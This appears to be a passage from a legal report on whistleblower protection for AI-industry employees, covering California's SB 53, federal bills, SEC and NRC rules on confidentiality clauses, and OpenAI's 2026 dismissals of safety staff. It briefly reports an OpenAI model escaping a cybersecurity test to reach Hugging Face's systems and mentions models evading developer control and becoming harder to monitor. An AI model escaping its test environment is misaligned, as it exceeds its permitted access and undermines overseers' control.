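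- give expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carry out a cyberattack, or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- evade the control of its developer or user.

A very serious danger can still fall outside this definition. LawAI gives the example of a model that provides excellent instructions for conventional explosives, which are not on the list of weapons, however many people a bomb might kill. The act also excludes information from the model if people could find it elsewhere in much the same form, and it does not count a fall in the value of a company's shares as property damage.

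Sayidali, Ganz and Koch suggest a harder case in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (2026). In July 2026 an OpenAI model broke out of a cybersecurity test and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Suppose an employee had seen the danger and warned the government beforehand. Under SB 53, the employee could have argued that the model might evade its developer's control, but would also have needed reason to expect more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage.

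In version B, a biological weapon is a kind of harm that SB 53 covers, and it could easily injure more than 50 people. The engineer's difficulty is that a missing test shows only that nobody checked whether the model was dangerous. A judge might find reasonable cause if early results suggested, or the company's own staff had predicted, that the model could give expert help. If all earlier models had performed badly on the test and the new one was only slightly more capable, the engineer would probably lose. SB 53 therefore helps employees least when the company has avoided collecting the evidence.

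The whistleblower chapter has no trade secret exception like the one in section 1102.5. But an engineer who knowingly reported version B would not have the federal trade secret immunity. If the report included the test questions and answers, the company could try a trade secret claim even if it could not enforce the NDA.

Large developers must also give covered employees an anonymous way to report internally, with monthly updates on what the company has done. The company must share the reports with its directors and officers at least quarterly, except with those a report accuses. If the company breaks the rules, a covered employee can ask a court for an injunction, and the court must consider the chilling effect on colleagues who may fear asserting the same rights.

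Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* advises employers to review their contracts and warns of penalties of up to $1 million per violation. Under the act, those penalties apply to false statements, missing documents, unreported incidents and breaches of a company's own framework, but not to an unlawful NDA, although employees can sue and recover their lawyers' fees.

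The public will learn slowly how much employees use the act. Starting in January 2027, the Attorney General must publish an annual report on their disclosures, containing only anonymised, combined information. The public may therefore never hear about individual employees who use the act successfully, while disputes such as OpenAI's October 2026 dismissals receive wide attention.

### Telling a member of Congress

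An employee might reasonably report Version B to a legislator, who can propose a law against skipping the test. The statutes differ on whether they protect an employee who does. New York's section 740 lists Congress, the state legislatures, and their members and employees, so it would cover an email to a senator's aide.

Section 1102.5 is less helpful. It plainly covers testimony at a congressional hearing, but a single member of Congress is not obviously a "government agency", so an engineer who writes to one before any inquiry has begun may not be protected. Even at a hearing, the statute protects the engineer only if they have reason to suspect a violation, so it would not cover testimony about version B.

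SB 53 permits disclosure to "a federal authority" but does not define the term. There is a good argument that it covers a congressional committee that can investigate AI companies and demand documents, and a weaker one that it covers an individual member. The statute does not list California's own legislators as permitted recipients, but the Attorney General may pass an employee's report on to them after giving strong consideration to trade secrets and security.

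### Three federal proposals

A federal law would cover employees wherever they worked and could explicitly protect disclosures to Congress. Senator Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican, introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (S. 1792) on 15 May 2025 with two other Republicans and three Democrats. His office argues that NDAs and severance agreements discourage AI employees from making disclosures to the federal government, including Congress. In June 2026, Grassley and Chris Coons, a Democrat, proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill. The Great American AI Act, a House draft published the same month, also has whistleblower provisions.

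S. 1792 would protect people who report any violation of federal law connected with AI. According to Gitau and colleagues, it would also protect reports of a "substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security, but only if the company had failed to "appropriately respond" to it. Employees could report to their managers, the US Attorney General, a regulator or law enforcement agency, or any member or committee of Congress.

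S. 1792 would treat both versions of the engineer's story much the same way. The lie in version A violates SB 53, a state law, and the only violations the bill covers are federal ones. Unless the lie also broke a federal law, for example because the company used it to deceive investors, the engineer would have to prove a reasonable belief in the danger, just as in version B. The bill's list of recipients also leaves out state regulators and attorneys general, whom Gitau and colleagues want Congress to add. For now, an engineer who told California's Attorney General would need to rely on California law.

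The condition about the company's response could cause disputes in both versions. Suppose the company answered the engineer's complaint by adding a filter that blocks questions about dangerous pathogens. The company would say it had responded, but the engineer would object that nobody had checked whether the filter worked. Gitau and colleagues call the condition unprecedented in federal whistleblower law and expect courts to need years to settle its meaning.

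Two accounts differ on whether S. 1792 covers independent contractors. Gitau and colleagues report that it does, along with current and former employees. Sayidali and colleagues, who include three of the same people, describe the coverage of contractors as an improvement in the defence amendment, which suggests that S. 1792 lacks it. Gitau and colleagues are more likely to be right about S. 1792 because they refer to the bill's own definition. Both accounts support the conclusion that the amendment covers contractors.

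According to Sayidali and colleagues, all three proposals would make NDAs unenforceable against people who made protected disclosures. The proposals would also let employees take retaliation claims to court even if they had agreed to arbitration, a private procedure that usually keeps disputes out of public view. SB 53 has no such rule, and federal law often overrides state attempts to limit arbitration. Sayidali and colleagues consider Grassley's bill the strongest of the three and praise the Great American AI Act only "to an extent".

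None of the proposals was law in early December 2026. S. 1792 went to the Senate's Committee on Health, Education, Labor, and Pensions, and 22 organisations wrote to the committee's chairman in support of the bill. It will expire when this Congress ends in January 2027 unless both chambers pass it first.

The defence bill has better prospects because Congress treats it as essential. *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization Act* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) reports that the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a version by mid-October. The *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), dated 8 December, was still an unnumbered bill. The Grassley-Coons amendment will protect employees only if it is in the version that both chambers pass and the president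 signs.

The Great American AI Act was at an earlier stage. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte unveils bipartisan AI framework* (2026) reports that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released the act as a 269-page discussion draft to collect comments before introducing a bill. In July they carried part of it forward as the FRONTIER Act, which would require audits, incident reports and transparency from large developers. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that, by 17 September, the full House had not voted on any of the 11 AI bills its committees had approved over the summer.

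Federal legislation could also reduce the protection that some employees already have. The June draft would override state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it. If Congress preempted its ban on false safety statements, the engineer in version A would have to find another law that the company had broken. Section 1102.5 would probably survive because it is a general employment statute, but employees would have fewer violations to report under it.

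### The case that the laws are too narrow

AI developers invite outside organisations to test models before release, often without paying them. Researchers at these organisations are among the people most likely to notice a skipped test, but they are neither employees nor contractors of the developer, so S. 1792 would not protect them if the developer closed their accounts after an unwelcome report. Gitau and colleagues would extend protection to anyone who receives access to a non-public AI system under a written agreement.

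Another gap is the treatment of equity. S. 1792 offers double back pay to someone who loses a job through retaliation. Gitau and colleagues cite self-reported median pay of about $557,000 a year for engineers at Anthropic, with 44 to 57 per cent of it in equity. Assuming half of that pay was equity, an engineer out of work for a year would receive about $1.1 million if the court counted equity as pay and about $557,000 if it did not. Gitau and colleagues think the bill probably allows an employee to recover vested equity that a company has taken back, but they consider the law on unvested equity unsettled.

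Sayidali and colleagues propose a sentence that would define a clawback of equity as retaliation. That would help an employee whose units the company tries to cancel, but not one it excludes from share sales. A well-drafted rule would have to cover both.

The federal proposals also do little for an employee who has not yet decided to speak. They would override an NDA after a protected report, but would not penalise a company for keeping the clause in its contracts. Gitau and colleagues propose banning clauses that discourage protected reports, as the Securities and Exchange Commission's Rule 21F-17 already does for reports to that agency, and allowing fines of up to 1 per cent of a company's worldwide revenue for each violation. For a company with revenue of $5 billion, that is up to $50 million per violation, compared with the $10,000 penalty in section 1102.5.

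### The case that they are too broad

Companies have reason to worry that a broad whistleblower law would expose their trade secrets. To address this, LawAI suggests that Congress could protect only reports to a designated government office or hotline experienced in handling sensitive information. Such an office could keep a test's questions and answers more secure than a congressional office could. Members of Congress also have constitutional immunity for what they say in debate, so a company could not sue a member who revealed its secrets on the House floor.

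That solution could fail if the designated office had no power over a lawful danger, because the office might file the engineer's report about version B and do nothing. A better compromise would let employees tell Congress that the test never took place but require them to send any technical material to the secure office.

A vague standard is harder to fix. Gitau and colleagues defend the phrase "substantial and specific danger" because courts have interpreted it for three decades in cases about federal employees. But those cases offer little guidance on how likely an AI model must be to help a poisoner before the danger is substantial. Two competent engineers could disagree about whether the same test results meet the standard. A company might fear that any employee who lost an argument about a release date could report the dispute to the government as a danger.

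The reasonable-belief requirement excludes some of those reports, and New York's rule about telling a supervisor first gives the company a chance to respond. Extending protection to outside testers would also carry a risk, since a developer worried about disclosures could invite fewer testers. LawAI still favours covering outside testers, even volunteers, provided they report confidentially to the government.

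SB 53's numerical thresholds are more precise, but they exclude a model that might kill 40 people, and an engineer has to estimate the size of a disaster that nobody has studied. For confidential reports to officials, the looser standard seems better. If the engineer in version B is wrong about the model, an official spends some time on the report and the company has to answer questions. If the engineer is right but keeps quiet because the expected death toll is below the threshold, the model stays on the market untested.

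## Rules that penalise the clause itself

The public-policy defence and most whistleblower statutes help an employee who has already spoken. If 100 departing engineers sign an unlawful promise of silence and none reports anything, no court will consider the promise. Some regulators therefore act against a company merely for using such a clause.

Declaring a clause unenforceable is milder than penalising a company for using it. The Federal Trade Commission, which polices unfair business practices, has called franchise contracts "void and unenforceable" where they stop people from talking freely to an agency about possible violations, according to the National Law Review's *Government Agencies Report Whistleblowers Increase Efficiency and Deter Fraud* (2026). The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates investments, fines companies for such wording and has made several of them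 write to the people who signed. All 100 engineers would get that letter, including those who had never thought of asking a lawyer.

### What Rule 21F-17(a) forbids

Congress created the SEC's whistleblower programme in 2010. According to GAO, the programme pays awards to people whose original information leads to sanctions of more than $1 million. The SEC then adopted Rule 21F-17 to stop companies from discouraging tips. Under paragraph (a), "No person" may take "any action to impede an individual" from contacting SEC staff "directly" about a possible securities law violation (eCFR, *Staff communications with individuals reporting possible securities law violations*).

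"No person" includes private companies as well as listed ones. Kramer Levin's *SEC Whistleblower Protection Rule Not Restricted to Employee Whistleblowers* points out that the individual does not have to be an employee either. The SEC has settled with a brokerage and two investment advisers that impeded their own clients, although a National Law Review column questioned whether the agency's jurisdiction extends to everyone. If it does, an AI company could break the rule through the NDA it gives to an outside evaluator's researchers, whom most employment statutes do not cover.

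The rule gives enforcing a confidentiality agreement, or threatening to, as an example of impeding someone from contacting the SEC. The SEC also treats an agreement's wording as enough to break the rule, because a person who believes the clause may never call. It does not have to find anyone whom the clause silenced, and such people would be hard to find because they never contacted the agency.

The rule protects direct contact with the SEC, so a company may not require employees to get its approval first. In 2021 the SEC acted against Guggenheim Securities because its compliance manual required employees to get permission from the legal or compliance department before approaching the agency. Once an employee contacts the SEC, its staff may talk to that employee without the consent of the company's lawyer. The rule has an exception for certain information connected with a lawyer's representation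 of a client, so a company's own lawyers have less freedom under it than its engineers.

The last phrase limits the rule to possible securities violations because those are what the SEC polices. The violation only has to be possible, so the employee does not need proof. Few NDAs mention securities, but a clause that forbids all contact with government can still break the rule because it blocks reports to the SEC, even if the employee who signed it is worried about biological weapons. A clause that blocked only reports to California's Attorney General, a member of Congress or a journalist would not break the rule.

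### The fines for KBR and J.P. Morgan

The SEC first punished a company for restrictive confidentiality wording in April 2015. When KBR, a Texas engineering company, investigated complaints internally, its investigators had employees sign a statement before interviewing them as witnesses. The SEC's *In the Matter of KBR, Inc* (2015) quotes the statement, which prohibited witnesses from discussing the interview or its subject "without the prior authorization of the Law Department" and warned that they could lose their jobs if they did.

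The SEC did not know of any employee whom KBR's confidentiality statement had stopped from reporting, or of any time KBR had enforced it. KBR still paid a $130,000 penalty, rewrote the statement, and agreed to make reasonable efforts to contact employees in the United States who had signed it since August 2011. It had to send them the order and tell them they did not need permission to talk to the government. Like the other companies that settled, KBR neither admitted nor denied the findings.

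A test engineer could easily be given a statement like KBR's. If the engineer complained internally about the skipped test, the company's lawyers might open an investigation and ask for confidentiality "to protect the integrity of this review", the reason KBR gave. Keeping witnesses from comparing their stories is a legitimate aim, but it does not require stopping them from talking to a regulator.

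The largest penalty for impeding reports, as of November 2024, was $18 million, imposed over an agreement with customers. Between March 2020 and July 2023, J.P. Morgan Securities regularly asked retail clients to sign a confidential release if it had given them a credit or settlement of more than $1,000, according to the SEC's *J.P. Morgan to Pay $18 Million for Violating Whistleblower Protection Rule* (2024). InvestmentNews' *JPMorgan to pay $18M for blocking client contact with SEC* (2024) reports that clients could respond to an SEC inquiry about their accounts but could not approach the agency themselves. The First Circuit had rejected much the same arrangement in *Astra*, where the company wanted its employees to wait for a subpoena.

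J.P. Morgan's penalty was more than 130 times KBR's. The firm also accepted a formal censure, according to ThinkAdvisor's *J.P. Morgan to Pay $18M Over Whistleblower Violations* (2024). Its clauses had affected hundreds of clients over more than three years, long after the KBR order had served as a warning to other companies.

### When a savings clause fails

KBR's new wording is a useful model for a savings clause. It lets employees report possible violations of federal law to any government agency, including Congress, and says they need not ask the law department first or notify the company afterwards. An AI company that copied it would satisfy the SEC, but the clause would not cover the false report in version A, which violates SB 53, a California law, or the skipped test in version B, which violates no law. A clause for safety staff would also need to cover violations of state law and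 reports of serious danger.

Two companies paid penalties even though their agreements had savings clauses. One was Monolith Resources, a privately held clean-technology company in Nebraska with 236 employees. It told departing staff that nothing in their agreement would "limit in any way" their right to file a charge with an agency, but that they could not recover "money damages or other individual legal or equitable relief" that an agency awarded, according to JD Supra's *Implications of Two Recent SEC Enforcement Actions*.

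The SEC found that Monolith's agreements took away the reward that Congress offers for reporting. Awards range from 10 to 30 per cent of the money the government collects, so a tip that led it to collect $20 million could earn the whistleblower between $2 million and $6 million. Someone who expects reporting to end their career in the industry may be unwilling to do it without the prospect of an award. CFO Dive reports that only 22 people signed the agreements, and the SEC did not know of anyone who had been deterred from reporting. Monolith paid $225,000 and notified its former employees that they could accept awards, according to the SEC (2023).

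To receive separation pay from CBRE, a commercial property company, departing employees had to sign a statement that they had not filed a complaint against it with any agency. An engineer who had already reported the company to the SEC would have had to lie, reveal the report or give up the money.

In 2015 CBRE added a paragraph saying that employees were free to file charges and take part in investigations. The SEC found that the paragraph protected only future reports, so it could not fix a statement about past ones. Davis Polk reports that the SEC limited the penalty to $375,000 because CBRE cooperated and acted quickly to correct the problem. CBRE contacted 884 people who had signed the agreement in 2021 and 2022, and it changed more than 300 agreements and policy templates in 61 countries.

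A savings clause therefore has to cancel the specific restriction it accompanies. General permission to talk to agencies is not enough if the employer also uses the agreement to take away the reward for reporting or to ask about earlier reports, because an employee who reads both terms may reasonably believe the more threatening one.

### How often the SEC has used the rule

By November 2024 the SEC had brought 32 actions over efforts to impede reports since the programme began in 2011, according to The Anti-Fraud Coalition's *GAO Report Highlights Federal Protections for Whistleblowers*. Eleven of them came in fiscal 2024, which ended that September. The total is small compared with the number of contracts in use, but companies that fear investigation may change their standard contracts, and law firms publicise each new order to their clients.

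On 16 January 2025 the SEC settled with Two Sigma, an investment manager that paid $90 million in penalties, mainly for failing to fix known weaknesses in its computer models. The SEC also found that Two Sigma, like CBRE, had required departing employees to state that they had filed no complaint with any agency. Gary Gensler, who had led the SEC during the busiest period of enforcement, left office four days later.

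GAO published its review in March 2026, but its total stops at November 2024, and it is uncertain how actively the SEC has enforced the rule since then. The rule was still in force in June 2026, with the same wording. The usual time limit for federal civil penalties is five years, so a company that reads the SEC's present priorities as permission to restore old clauses could be penalised for them under later commissioners.

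Some lawyers think the SEC has gone too far. Holland & Knight's *Overblown?* (2022) criticised its aggressive enforcement. Bishop, in *SEC Settles More Rule 21F-17(a) Cases, But Has It Exceeded Its Authority?*, questioned its authority to make the rule, because Congress told the SEC to pay awards and banned retaliation but did not ban confidentiality clauses. The SEC replies that it needs the rule to make the programme work, since awards attract few tips from people who think they are forbidden to contact it.

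*Still More on Whether the SEC Exceeded Its Authority* (National Law Review, 2024) reports that Bishop found one decision on the question, in which a federal court in New York sided with the SEC. But in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024) the Supreme Court told judges to stop deferring to agencies' readings of unclear statutes, so a company that challenged the SEC in court would have a better chance now. Most companies have settled, which has left the SEC's interpretation largely untested.

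### The 2024 complaint about OpenAI

In July 2024, two months after OpenAI withdrew its threat to vested equity, whistleblowers from the company asked the SEC to investigate its agreements. The Washington Post reported on their seven-page letter to SEC chair Gary Gensler on 13 July. They alleged that OpenAI's non-disparagement clauses had no exception for reporting securities violations to the SEC, and that employees needed the company's consent before giving confidential information to federal authorities. They also said OpenAI had made staff waive their right to whistleblower awards. They wanted the SEC to collect all of OpenAI's NDAs, fine the company for each improper agreement, and have it tell current and former employees about their rights.

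OpenAI answered that its whistleblower policy protected employees' right to make protected disclosures. It added that it considered debate about the technology essential and had already removed non-disparagement terms from its exit process. That change helped people who left later, but it would not by itself excuse earlier agreements. Monolith and CBRE, for example, settled even though they had already corrected their wording.

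The allegation about consent matches almost exactly what KBR did, and if OpenAI's contracts contained such a term, it was the most serious of the three. The exit release that Vox published supports the allegation about awards more strongly, because its waiver of money from agency cases resembled Monolith's. OpenAI could reply that its employees gave up only money from OpenAI, whereas the government pays SEC awards. A lawyer could reasonably read the release that way, but a departing employee with seven days to sign might not have noticed the difference.

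No SEC action on the complaint is publicly known. This is little evidence of whether the complaint has merit, because the SEC investigates confidentially and often closes cases without announcing it.

### When a safety risk is also a securities matter

Companies can break securities law by misleading investors about safety. The law forbids statements about material facts that are false, or misleading because of what they omit, in connection with the purchase or sale of securities. A fact is material if a reasonable investor would probably consider it important. Shares in private companies are securities too, and in 2018 the SEC charged Theranos, which was privately held, with deceiving investors about its blood tests.

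Boeing's 737 MAX is a closer comparison. After the first of two crashes that together killed 346 people, Boeing assured the public that the aircraft was safe, although it had identified a continuing safety problem with a flight control system. The SEC does not regulate aircraft, but it charged Boeing with misleading investors with these assurances, and Boeing paid $200 million to settle the charges in 2022.

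Version A of the test engineer's story could lead to a similar case if the company included its false test result in a presentation to investors while raising money. The engineer could tell the SEC, and the company would violate Rule 21F-17(a) if it threatened to enforce the NDA against that report. The company might argue that one missing test was too minor to matter to investors, but that argument would be weak if a bad result would have delayed its main product by six months.

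Version B is harder because the company said nothing about the missing test. In *Macquarie Infrastructure v. Moab Partners* (2024), the Supreme Court held that pure silence does not violate the part of the SEC's main anti-fraud rule that covers misleading statements. But if the company had told investors that it tested every model for biological risks before release, skipping the test would have made that statement false. An engineer may never have seen what the company told investors, and might need a lawyer's help to find out.

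The engineer's protection against dismissal also depends on whom they tell. In *Digital Realty Trust v. Somers* (2018), the Supreme Court held that the 2010 act's ban on retaliation covers only people who have reported to the SEC. An engineer who complains to a manager and is fired before contacting the SEC would need protection from another statute.

### The nuclear industry's wider ban

Nuclear regulation offers a model that does not depend on investors. In 1987 Joseph Macktal, an electrician who had raised safety concerns at the Comanche Peak nuclear plant in Texas, settled a retaliation complaint against the builder Brown & Root, a predecessor of KBR. The settlement restricted his testimony about the plant. In response to settlements of this kind, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) adopted a rule against them in 1990.

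The rule for reactors, 10 CFR 50.7(f), covers any agreement that affects an employee's pay or conditions, including the settlement of a retaliation complaint. Such an agreement may not contain a provision that would "prohibit, restrict, or otherwise discourage" protected activity (Code of Federal Regulations, 2011). The NRC's *Sanctions for Discrimination Against Employees Who Raise Safety Concerns* lists the agency's parallel rules for other activities, such as nuclear waste disposal and spent fuel storage.

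"Discourage" is broader than "prohibit". If a clause would put employees off making a report, a company could not defend it by showing that, read carefully, it permitted one. Monolith's waiver of awards would probably fail this test without debate over whether it impeded anyone.

The nuclear rule also covers more subjects. The eCFR text of one of the parallel rules says employees may inform the NRC or their employer about potential violations "or other matters" within the NRC's area of responsibility. A nuclear engineer can therefore report a danger that breaks no rule, as long as it falls within that area. If AI had an equivalent rule, the engineer in version B would not have to show a broken law or a likely death toll, and the company could not put a clause in the engineer's contract that discouraged the report.

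The NRC's rule would be hard to copy for AI without also copying some of the system around it. The NRC licenses reactors, employs specialists who can judge a technical warning, and can suspend or revoke a licence if the holder violates the rule. No American agency has comparable authority over AI developers. A rule that protected reports on matters within an agency's responsibility would achieve little until some agency was responsible for the risks being reported. Some proposals to copy the SEC's rule for AI avoid this problem by listing the protected subjects in the statute.

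### Severance agreements and the labour board

Under the labour board's 2023 decision in *McLaren Macomb*, the Michigan hospital case, an employer breaks the law just by offering a severance agreement that tends to limit employees' rights under Section 7 of the National Labor Relations Act. Section 7 gives employees, unionised or not, the right to act together over pay and working conditions, including safety (Thompson Coburn, *Employer-Friendly NLRB Change Seemingly on the Horizon*, 2026). The decision applies to companies in nearly every industry.

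The National Labor Relations Board judges a clause by everything it forbids. A promise never to criticise the company also bars employees from complaining together about pay or dangerous working hours, which Section 7 of the National Labor Relations Act protects. Offering that promise can therefore be illegal even if the test engineer only wants to talk about a model's potential to help someone make biological weapons, which is a danger to the public, while Section 7 mainly covers employees' own conditions. The Board can order the company to withdraw the clause and post a notice, but it cannot impose a fine.

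The Act does not protect supervisors, meaning people who use independent judgement on the employer's behalf to hire, discipline, assign or direct others. Job titles and high pay do not determine who is a supervisor. An engineer who runs tests alone would normally have Section 7 rights. The head of the testing team, who assigns the work, might not, even though that person is more likely to know why the company skipped a test. If the company gave both of them the same exit papers, the Board might find that it broke the law only by offering them to the engineer.

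*McLaren Macomb* may not remain law much longer. The Sixth Circuit ruled against the hospital in *NLRB v. McLaren Macomb* (2024) but declined to decide whether the Board's new standard was right, according to the National Law Review's *Sixth Circuit Explicitly Sidesteps the NLRB's McLaren Macomb Decision* (2024). In February 2025 the Board's acting general counsel, its chief prosecutor, withdrew a memo that had explained the decision to employers, as Venable's *Will the NLRB Revisit McLaren Macomb?* (2026) reports. Withdrawing the memo did not change the law, and one of the Board's judges applied the decision as recently as May 2026.

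The Board itself had applied the McLaren standard a month earlier to Prime Communications, a telecom retailer whose non-disparagement clause was expressly meant to be "as broad as possible", according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *NLRB Reaffirms Limits on Severance Agreements* (2026). The Board traditionally overturns a precedent only with three votes, and Franczek's *NLRB Maintains McLaren Severance Agreement Standard for Now* explains that it did not have them.

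That obstacle disappeared on 7 August 2026, when the Senate confirmed a third Republican member, giving the party a 3-1 majority, according to Taft's *A New NLRB Majority*. On 26 August the general counsel, Crystal Carey, listed *McLaren Macomb* among the decisions she wanted the Board to overturn. Benesch reports that she had already argued for overturning it in a pending case, *Valley Radiology*. The new majority reversed its first precedent in September, but that precedent concerned discipline for workers' outbursts, according to Law360's *NLRB Nixes Precedent Shift On Worker Outbursts*.

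As of early December 2026, the Board is not known to have overturned *McLaren Macomb*. If it does, it could return to its 2020 position that merely offering such an agreement is not illegal. An engineer would then need further evidence, such as proof that the employer had also punished staff for organising. The SEC's rule would still apply to the same exit papers, for both the engineer and the head of testing, but only if the papers discouraged them from talking to the SEC.

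## What a company can do after a disclosure

Suppose the test engineer has told someone about the skipped test and the company has found out. Suing over the NDA would repeat the allegation in a public document, and a judgment might take years. The company has quicker options, several of which don't require a judge.

### Dismissal

A company can dismiss an employee in a single meeting, usually without having to prove a breach of contract, though it may be liable later if it fired them for a protected disclosure. The employee's salary and equity vesting stop on dismissal. Suppose the engineer has a $4 million grant on the four-year schedule in OpenAI's 2023 equity terms. Dismissal after 18 months would leave the engineer with $1.5 million in vested units and no chance to earn the other $2.5 million. An engineer on an H-1B work visa would usually have 60 days to find a new employer, change status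 or leave the country.

In April 2024 OpenAI fired two researchers over alleged leaks: Leopold Aschenbrenner, who worked on controlling future superhuman AI, and Pavel Izmailov, a reasoning researcher who had spent some time on safety. The Decoder's *OpenAI fires two AI safety researchers for alleged leaks*, which relays a report by The Information, could not establish what they were supposed to have leaked. That June, Aschenbrenner told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel he had shared a brainstorming document on safety with three outside researchers, after removing anything he thought sensitive. He also said OpenAI had held it against him that he sent board members a memo criticising its security. OpenAI denied that the concerns he raised had led to his departure. Less has come out about Izmailov's dismissal.

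On 1 October 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had fired three more safety staff: Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak and Balesni had worked on the company's investigation of the July break-in at Hugging Face. OpenAI had also asked METR to investigate the incident independently, and Korbak was METR's technical contact. Wang was a program manager, according to Forlini's *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (2026).

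OpenAI alleged that the three had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures". According to Nolan, Bloomberg reported that some of this information concerned the architecture of OpenAI's infrastructure. OpenAI later told Fortune that it had found a pattern of misconduct with multiple violations, but it did not describe them or link the firings to METR or Hugging Face. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) quotes a public statement in which the company said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

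The researchers responded on 8 October with a joint letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies and separate social media posts. Korbak said OpenAI told him orally that it was firing him for how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, the letter by Korbak, Wang and Balesni, adds that the Hugging Face investigation was unprecedented, that the company was writing its policies as the work went on, and that Korbak tried to follow the policies in place at the time.

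Balesni had been arranging commitments between AI companies to keep their models' written reasoning readable, so that people can check it for signs of misbehaviour. He says he discussed this work with board members and senior executives, consulted his managers throughout, and removed sensitive details from materials before sharing them. According to *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch, 2026), he was told that OpenAI no longer trusted him because he was "speaking too much to third party safety organizations".

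Wang says OpenAI's stated reason in her case was that she had accessed an executive's email. The company had given her that access for recruiting. By her account, she asked the IT department to remove it when she no longer needed it, but the department did not. Her inbox mixed the executive's messages with her own. She says she opened a sensitive one by accident and told the executive within minutes.

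All three researchers deny being the source of an article in The Information about whether OpenAI's latest models were becoming harder to monitor. They also mention a rumour about a board-level memo, which they say OpenAI never raised with them. OpenAI has published no evidence for its allegations, and the letter is the researchers' account. An outsider therefore cannot tell whether they broke a rule, or whether OpenAI would have fired other staff for the same thing.

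### Outside evaluators as recipients

When a company invites an evaluator in and appoints an employee to talk to it, the employee does not breach the NDA by sharing information within that assignment, because the company has agreed to the disclosure. Korbak and OpenAI seem to disagree about how much he was permitted to disclose. The best evidence would be his written instructions, METR's agreement with OpenAI and the messages themselves, none of which is public.

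An employee who goes beyond that permission has little legal protection. Bullock, the LawAI lawyer whom Nolan quotes, thinks a disclosure to an outside safety organisation "probably shouldn't be" protected. Without a contract, a company has no say over how a private organisation stores the secrets it receives, and the organisation may not have a government office's legal duties. But an evaluator may be the only recipient able to judge a technical warning within days.

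OpenAI had publicly welcomed evaluators shortly before the firings. After the break-in, it had let two safety organisations, METR and Redwood Research, work inside the company for six days, which critics thought was too short. On 12 September, Sam Altman called giving independent evaluators "employee-like access" a great idea. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, then signed a White House accord in which AI companies agreed to work with an external auditor or evaluator. President Trump called this commitment "morally binding".

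Koch and his co-authors, who help AI whistleblowers, accuse OpenAI of promising to share information with evaluators and then firing people for doing so. That criticism is strong if the three employees shared only what their jobs required. But a company can give METR broad access and still insist on deciding which employee sends what. The allegation about Wang's email also has no obvious connection with evaluators.

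The researchers ask OpenAI to set out clearly how staff may work with external safety organisations. A written rule could name the people at METR who may receive information, list the subjects that need a manager's approval, and specify whom to ask about requests the list doesn't cover. An engineer would then know before sending a file whether it was allowed, and OpenAI could more easily prove a violation.

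As of early December 2026, none of the three is publicly known to have sued OpenAI. Greg Casar, a member of Congress, said the company appeared to have fired whistleblowers and promised to send it a demand for transparency. In the same week, California's Attorney General served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena about cybersecurity incidents and risks involving its models. Section 1102.5 would have protected an employee who gave those investigators evidence of a suspected violation, even if it did not protect an employee who sent the same evidence to METR.

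### Proving retaliation

A fired employee who sues under a whistleblower statute must first identify a protected disclosure. If the test engineer spoke only to METR, the case probably fails, whatever the company's motives. The joint letter by the three OpenAI researchers describes authorised work and open debate, but no report of a legal violation to a manager or an official. They may have made such a report and left it out of the letter. For a retaliation case under California law, they would need either that report or a report of catastrophic risk that SB 53 protects.

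The employee must then connect the disclosure to the dismissal. Employers seldom admit to punishing a report, and a confidentiality breach is a convenient reason to give because it may well have happened. Several statutes therefore require the employee to show only that the report was a contributing factor, meaning that it played some part in the decision, even if there were other reasons.

The US Supreme Court explained this standard in *Murray v. UBS Securities* (2024). Trevor Murray analysed mortgage-backed securities for the bank UBS, and securities rules required him to certify that his reports reflected his own views. He told his supervisor that two leaders of the trading desk were pressing him to slant the reports. UBS fired him shortly afterwards, and a jury awarded him about $900,000 under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. An appeals court threw out the verdict because the trial judge had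 not told the jury that Murray had to prove retaliatory intent.

The Supreme Court unanimously reversed that ruling. Murray had to prove that his report contributed to the dismissal, but not that UBS bore him ill will for it. This helps a whistleblower whose manager sincerely believes that they have become untrustworthy and that the team would work better without them. The manager may feel no hostility, but the report still contributed to the dismissal.

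Once the employee has proved that the report was a contributing factor in the employer's action, the employer can still win by showing that it would have taken the same action without the report. Under Sarbanes-Oxley, it must show this by clear and convincing evidence, meaning that its account must be highly probable, not just more likely than the alternative. The California Supreme Court confirmed in *Lawson v. PPG Architectural Finishes* (2022) that the same two steps apply to section 1102.5, and the legislature wrote them into SB 53.

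Suppose in version A the engineer tells the Attorney General about the false safety report on 1 March and lets a manager know. On 10 March the engineer emails the same spreadsheet to METR without permission, and on 15 March the company fires the engineer over the email. The two-week gap suggests that the report to the Attorney General contributed to the firing. The company would answer that it fires anyone who sends test results outside the company, and it could support this with a written policy and records of earlier dismissals for the same thing. If a colleague who had sent METR a similar file got only a warning, that defence would be much weaker.

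The company's position is weaker if the only breach it can point to is the report to the Attorney General. It cannot plausibly claim that it would have fired the engineer anyway, because without the report there would have been no breach. If the engineer also copied files, a court would consider separately whether the copying was reasonable.

Reporting in secret has a drawback here, because a report cannot have contributed to the managers' decision if they had never heard of it. If the engineer had told nobody at the company about the call to the Attorney General, the managers could say they knew only about METR. The engineer would then need some evidence that they knew about the call or suspected it.

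Murray's own case shows that the standard still has limits. In 2025, more than thirteen years after he complained to his supervisor, the appeals court ordered a new trial, this time because the judge had told the jury that a contributing factor was one that "tended to affect in any way" the decision. Two of the three appeals judges thought the jury might have found for Murray without deciding that his report had actually played a part.

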